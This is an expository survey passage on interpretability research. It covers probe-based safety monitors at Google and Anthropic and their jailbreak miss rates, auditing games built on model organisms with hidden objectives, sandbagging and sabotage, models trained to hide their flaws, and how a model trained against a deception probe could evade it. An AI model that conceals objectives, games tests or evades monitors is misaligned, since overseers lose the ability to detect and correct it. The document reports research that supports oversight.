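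*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this check to probes trained to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only an activation's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, which means they use information besides position.

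Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For the bleach advertisement, a researcher would erase whatever lets a probe recognise harmful requests, then see whether the model still refuses. If it still refuses, either the refusal didn't depend on that information or the model has a backup. If it stops refusing, the researcher still has to check that the erasure didn't just damage the model, for instance by testing whether erasing the same number of random directions has the same effect.

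Recent intervention experiments on harm have had mixed results. The direction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* seems to affect the model's judgement, but the probe in Reblitz-Richardson's study missed most of what drove refusals.

### The probes that guard Gemini and Claude

A company that wants to block dangerous requests may not care whether its model uses the information a probe reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the monitors that Google has deployed on Gemini. The probes add little computation because Gemini has already computed the activations they read. The researchers estimate that running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check each request.

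The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to look for cyberattacks.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
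| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in several hundred thousand words of code hardly affects the result. The selected probe averages over about ten pieces of text at a time and takes the highest average. This solved most of the problem with long prompts, even though Kramár and colleagues trained the probe only on short ones and had no account of how Gemini recognises an attack.

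The overall comparison uses a single error figure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%, so on accuracy alone the probe's uplift was slightly negative. The paper claims at one point that a variant of the probe outperforms every language model tested, but it reports an error of 2.50% for that variant. The error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the error bars are wide.

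*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with almost equal weight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a system that runs one large classifier on everything. The system in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

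The probe saved money, and in tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe combined with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than two classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe making different mistakes from the classifiers, so access to the model's internals helped in a way that a second classifier reading the text did not.

They also paid people to attack the full system. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier version without the probe. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that the system with the probe was about as hard to break as the earlier version, at an eighth of the cost.

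This is the best case for detection without a mechanism, since both companies could measure errors on a task close to the one they needed done. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their probes to reproduce another classifier's judgements from Claude's activations. That training rewards the probe for matching the classifier, regardless of what Claude does with the information.

### Editing facts in the wrong place

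Knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help someone change it. The developers of ROME, a 2022 method that rewrites a fact by altering the weights of one layer, chose the layer with *causal tracing*. This is a form of patching, which works as follows for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
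2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how far the probability recovers.

If it recovers to 0.462, the restored layers have closed half of the gap, so the tracing effect is 0.5. On average, the effect was largest in fairly early layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

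Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, trying nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

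If an edit raises the false answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.92, the rewrite score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers, although a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

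One reason for caution is that ROME worked at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they also tried other editing methods, measures of success and goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it, and the tracing effect never explained more than about three additional percentage points of the variation. The link was strongest in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, but even there, always editing a fairly early layer worked better than using the tracing results.

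Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, yet the edits worked. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They conclude that where a model carries a fact is a separate question from where best to intervene, so tracing could locate a fact correctly and still be useless for choosing which layer to edit.

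If a tool can edit well without describing the mechanism, a successful edit is poor evidence of where something is located in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca 7B. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The model's answers became more truthful. Steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the choice of heads seemed to matter.

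Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors, which came from average activations, with the best edits they could find by training on the same heads. The random heads now worked as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough alone, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe. They suspect the first comparison was unfair because the steering vectors and the probes came from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe would also get a poor steering vector.

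A trained edit can add a behaviour to a head that previously played no part in it, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the chosen heads matter in normal use. But a team that stopped after the first comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what editing had shown, even with a significant result and a control group.

### Steering through a dormant pathway

A direction that predicts a behaviour may be a poor way to control it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of making four language models write about a chosen topic. Probe directions did worse than a method that translates activations into the model's own vocabulary, perhaps because the probes had picked up accidental correlations. Simple prompting did better than any of these interventions, as it did in AXBENCH.

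Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x*. Its three internal units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the input reaches the output only through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*.

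Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each unit.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

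The output becomes 5, as if the researcher had patched h₃. The combined direction would also make a perfect probe, because its value is always proportional to the input. The direction passes both a detection test and a steering test, although the network doesn't normally use it to produce the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. In the neurons of a layer that contributes little to the task, they found a direction that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all the layer's neurons at once slightly increased the preference.

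A direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, kept much more of its effect under a similar check. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the check, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and by 127.5% after it. DAS can therefore find both faithful and misleading directions, and a successful patch isn't always enough to distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues even found a working direction among the neurons after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

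Dormant pathways may also explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues showed that, over a wide range of layers, ROME's edits closely resemble interventions along a single direction. Nearly all of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore. An edit could therefore open a new route to the false answer whether or not the layer had stored the true one. Makelov and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in ROME, since editing is meant to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

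### Are these directions really illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They developed DAS and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in ways that later computation ignores, so the group sees no reason for a faithful direction to exclude that variation.

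They also argue that the check would reject h₃, the real pathway in the tiny network. The output weights the three units in the proportions 0, 2 and 1. The h₃ direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5.

But that result depends on the vector's length, and Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. If the researcher rescales the shorter vector to length 1, the patched units are 1, 1.6 and 1.8, the output is 5, and h₃ passes. The misleading combination of h₁ and h₂ passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the part of each candidate that doesn't affect the output leaves both pointing in that direction. So we can't tell from this tiny network whether the check works.

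The objections to the experiments on real models don't depend on this calculation. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. In a separate experiment on facts, they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only have learned to return the other answer in the pair.

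Makelov and colleagues admit that the true mechanism is hard to define. The layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and a patch might separate them. They find this unlikely, partly because directions that work also turn up with random weights. Both sides accept that the patches change the output, and they mainly disagree about what counts as an explanation. A pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs explains very little to someone who wants to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

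### When to expect failure

An unfaithful tool works as long as what it reads or changes stays connected to the behaviour that matters. New data can break this connection by accident. For example, Google's linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones. A better design fixed this without any account of the mechanism, but Kramár and colleagues had to test long prompts to discover the problem.

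Attackers look for such gaps. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a monitor that reads only the text, missed 20.7%. Experts using automated tools also broke the version of Anthropic's system that had no probe. Black-box monitors can therefore fail under attack too, so a probe's failure under attack doesn't by itself show that an unfaithful account of the model caused the failure.

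Training against the tool is different because the model can change. Suppose developers train the tiny copying network further and penalise it whenever a detector that reads h₁ and h₂ can work out the input. The network can set h₁ to 0 for every input, which defeats the detector and leaves the output unchanged. A detector that reads h₃ is harder to evade because the network needs h₃ to produce its output. The network would have to learn to send the copy through h₂, rather than just drop a signal it never used. This is still possible, so even a faithful detector offers no guarantee.

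If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to change what the probe reads and go on deceiving. This matters less for the monitors that Google and Anthropic have built, because people who attack Gemini and Claude through a chat window can't retrain the models.

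## Which tools help in auditing games?

Google and Anthropic could train their probes because they knew which requests they wanted to catch. A team that checks a new model before release may not know which flaw to look for. Researchers test tools for this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. In most comparisons so far, black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have beaten white-box tools, which read or change its internals. But the results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw.

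### How a game works

1. Researchers train a flaw into a model and check that it now behaves as intended. They call the result a *model organism*.
2. They train the model not to confess. Otherwise, an investigator could simply ask it what is wrong.
3. They give investigators different tools. One group might only be able to chat with the model, while another can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE).
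4. They compare how often each group identifies the flaw.

Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know the right answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tried an earlier version of this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 *trojans*, flaws that appear only when the input contains a specific trigger, and tested whether interpretability tools could find them. Sixteen tools that highlight the important parts of an input often failed, even with access to data that contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues also tested seven methods that generate their own inputs, because a tool that only analyses existing data will miss flaws that the data never triggers.

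Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced auditing games for language models in 2025. Their model organism was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. It pursued whatever it expected to score highly with a *reward model*, a program that imitates human raters and often scores chatbots during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses this model and describes how it was trained. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An investigator who noticed the chocolate in its recipes still had to work out the objective behind it.

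*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may seem, because when interpretability tools helped in earlier experiments with this model, they did so by leading the auditor to the training data that had caused the behaviour (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). In a real audit, such data could be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

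People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests. The game had ten model organisms and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often a tool works. SAEs and probes looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming.

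AI agents can play auditing games as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. False alarms also matter, because an investigator who flags every model will catch every flawed one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for both missed saboteurs and false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. This game was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

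### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares black-box and white-box tools on three kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another assumes the user is a woman (or a man, in a second version) when giving advice, but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction. A smaller language model plays the investigator.

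Language models continue whatever text they receive, and the best black-box methods relied on this. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model not to confess may mainly affect what it writes as the assistant.

The white-box methods included SAEs and the *logit lens*. A language model normally converts its final layer's activation into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this conversion to an activation from a middle layer, which can reveal a word that the model represents but doesn't output.

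On ordinary requests, white-box output improved the investigator's guesses in most settings, compared with seeing only the request and the answer. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original model, before it had learned the secret. That output didn't help, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something specific to the secret-keeping models.

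Black-box tools did best when the prompts asked about the secret directly. They succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and the encoded instructions. White-box tools also helped in those two settings, but less. Every method mostly failed on the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that white-box tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. In that case, even a perfectly faithful account of the refusal wouldn't reveal the secret. A black-box tool can avoid this problem by making the model write something that requires the secret.

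The comparison also depended on the training data. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

### AuditBench

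A benchmark should include several training choices if a single one can make a tool look good. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. All the models in the main experiment are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional chatbot called PRISM-4.

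The researchers planted each behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, or 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

To prevent confessions, the researchers first collected answers in which a model playing PRISM-4 confessed to an automated attacker. Another model then rewrote these answers to remove the confessions. A milder form of training used the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. A stricter form also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it produced models that confessed less often.

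The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in every set-up except the baseline it had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it submitted ten guesses and won if any was right. In each set-up, Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs.

The most successful set-ups were *scaffolded*, meaning that a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them on the target and gave the agent the results. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

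| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start to the answer, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last row is a white-box tool. The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles (which answer questions about activations in words). Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

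The effect of white-box tools depended on how the model was trained. The next table gives the average success rate with the five tools minus the rate with chat alone.

| Flaw planted with | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

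Even in the top row, the uplift is negative when white-box tools are compared with the best method that doesn't need access to internals. The tools averaged 46.9% on those models, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%.

Much of the black-box tools' lead comes from the models that learned from documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two groups of these models, which implies an average of about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may produce similar text when it continues a document, so this tool, like those in the earlier Anthropic experiments, may have succeeded partly by recovering training data. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stricter training, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

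The set-up also put some white-box tools at a disadvantage. An agent with a scaffolded tool could give the helper model a hint and ask for new prompts, but the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle always read activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the oracle answered the same question each time. For example, an agent that suspected a bias about AI regulation couldn't use them to examine a conversation on that topic. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the tools would probably improve the results. But they also tuned several tools on 12 of the models with milder training and included those models in the results, which may have slightly inflated the tools' gains on those 12.

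Model organisms can have accidental flaws as well as planted ones. A data error had taught many of the models with stricter training to invent replies from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, and the results above come from the retrained models. All the planted behaviours are narrow additions to an existing model, and it is unclear whether success at finding them transfers to behaviour that arose naturally (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

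### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a model read all of the tool's output and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

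The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version on the document-planted behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. On the easiest group of models, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 points and Petri's reports lowered it by 5.

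Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Such a clue is much easier to interpret once someone has explained the flaw.

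The agent did better when it had a clue about what to ask. One model is sceptical of AI regulation only when it discusses specific laws. For the version with documents and milder training, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with the SAE. The SAE showed features for regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

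The tool-to-agent gap shows that even a test based on the right task can overestimate a tool if the test leaves out the person or agent who has to use it. The gap is the difference between two measures of usefulness, one with an agent and one without, so it isn't evidence that faithful tools are less useful.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language as input. For example, a researcher could give it three activations from a film review and ask whether the review is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) hoped that a model trained on enough simple questions would learn to answer much harder ones.

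The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. The question contains a placeholder for each activation, and after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here *v* is the activation from the model under study, *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a similar scale.

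Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it should use;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- activations from a passage, from which the oracle had to predict the words just before or after it.

The activations came only from the original model. The researchers tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models without further training. An oracle got the secret word right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, higher than the best earlier white-box tool (52%) but lower than black-box tools, which scored over 90%. Oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on the other two secrets.

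Each answer took a single direct question, while earlier methods had needed up to four manually tuned steps. But an oracle can give a confident wrong answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that repeating the question helps identify unreliable answers. In their version of the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed this filter.

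### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question, so an auditor can read its descriptions without having a theory to test. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, writes the descriptions, and another copy, the reconstructor, turns them back into activations.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two copies only on reconstruction from the start, the verbaliser produced nonsense. So they first had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This initial training gave a reconstruction score of about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

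In the main stage of training, reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. This stage raised the three Claude autoencoders to final scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether descriptions contained information such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. This autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction score of the three autoencoders but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against using reconstruction to compare autoencoders.

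The rate of false claims, however, stayed about the same throughout training. A false claim can still earn some reward if it helps the reconstructor identify what the text is about. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention, but the name still conveyed that the topic was Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction most, and removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones.

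*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers replaced Claude's initial guesses with entirely implausible statements, then trained the autoencoder as usual. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as one that had started from plausible guesses, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Reconstruction alone can't account for the sensible descriptions in Anthropic's version, which must depend heavily on how training began.

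There is also some evidence that Anthropic's descriptions capture information the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the autoencoder's description mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", but it produced the intended result only about half the time. This intervention tests faithfulness more directly than reconstruction does, but only for the part of the description the researchers changed.

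### Autoencoders in an auditing game

For their auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model that tries to please reward models. They trained an autoencoder and an SAE on general text, without the documents about the fictional study, then gave them to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew of reward model biases as a documented phenomenon.

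Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder helped agents connect such oddities to their cause, but didn't significantly increase the number they found.

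This is a success for a white-box tool, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. When agents could search only the first stage of that data, which contained the invented documents, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

The researchers also knew which layer to train the autoencoder on, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there, just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some individual biases but never reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose, and trying several would take a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to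 write, so auditors can't generate one for every activation in a long conversation.

### Do the descriptions reveal anything new?

A description can be accurate without giving an auditor any information about the model's internals. If an activation comes from a sentence about the United States and the verbaliser mentions dollars, it may have inferred the sentence and answered from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internals but not from ordinary use of the model. They tested two verbalisers that predate the Claude autoencoders, one specially trained and one not, on questions about facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and no activations.

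| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbaliser | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither verbaliser did better than a model that had only read the text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. On most of the questions, this worked about as well as the trained verbaliser. So a high score on such a benchmark may mean only that the activations preserve the input.

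The researchers also taught a model facts about invented people, which a verbaliser couldn't already know. When the facts fitted the people's names, so that someone with a Polish-sounding name might come from Poland, the trained verbaliser got the country right 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used made-up countries. With the shuffled facts, the verbalisers' answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned.

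That is strong evidence that these verbalisers often answered from their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they ignored information in the activations, because there may have been little there to find. In a related test with more invented people, a linear probe got only 18% to 38% of the facts right.

The secret-word test of Karvonen and colleagues avoids much of this criticism. The oracle is a version of the original model, which never learned the secret, and the prompt doesn't contain the secret either. The oracle's score of 21% is therefore better evidence of privileged information than a much higher score on questions about currencies. The encoded-instruction test is less convincing, because an oracle that recovered the prompt might decode some of the instruction on its own.

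Bauer and colleagues tried to remove the problem from the training data. They cut a model's written reasoning in two and had Claude write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possibly answerable from the model's activations. Replacing the old question-and-answer data with these questions raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes raised it to 0.435, and the new oracles were less vague and made fewer false claims. But Bauer and colleagues concede that in many settings, someone could learn just as much by reading the model's reasoning.

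Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model with the full text would probably pass their five tests of informativeness too. Their auditing result is harder to explain this way, because the conversations didn't mention the hidden objective. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same invented documents. It may have recognised a chocolate recipe and recalled the study from its own training, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. In that case, an auditor would still have found the right objective, but the description wouldn't faithfully describe the activation.

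A verbaliser that has never learned the hidden objective would avoid this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests this is feasible, because autoencoders trained for an original model reconstruct activations from lightly retrained versions almost as well. If such an autoencoder revealed an objective that only the retrained model had learned, the information would have to come from the activations.

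*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also compares descriptions of activations with the text itself. In one test, the language model Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of the writers of English essays. It saw either the essay or descriptions of four to eight activations from it. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen information that it hadn't reported from the essay, although a better reader might have found the same clues there. The test also doesn't show whether Qwen uses a writer's native language when it predicts the next word.

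## Do tools that help in auditing games explain ordinary model behaviour?

Three kinds of tool that had helped in auditing games did not help when researchers tried them on behaviour that nobody had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, August 2026) collects odd responses that language models give to ordinary prompts, then asks an AI agent to predict which changes to the prompt would have changed the response. Agents that could use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation.

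Because nobody had planted this behaviour, there was no answer key, so Karvonen's team needed another way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

### Explanations as predictions

The team chose *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input changed. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this standard to explanations that models write in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works.

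Chen and colleagues wrote further questions of this kind for each explanation, kept those to which the explanation implied an answer, and calculated

precision = questions where the model's answer matches the reader's prediction / all questions kept

The explanations GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their answers had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. It then answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so people's approval of an explanation did not indicate whether it would help them predict the model.

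Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person must also be able to use the explanation. For example, a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will do.

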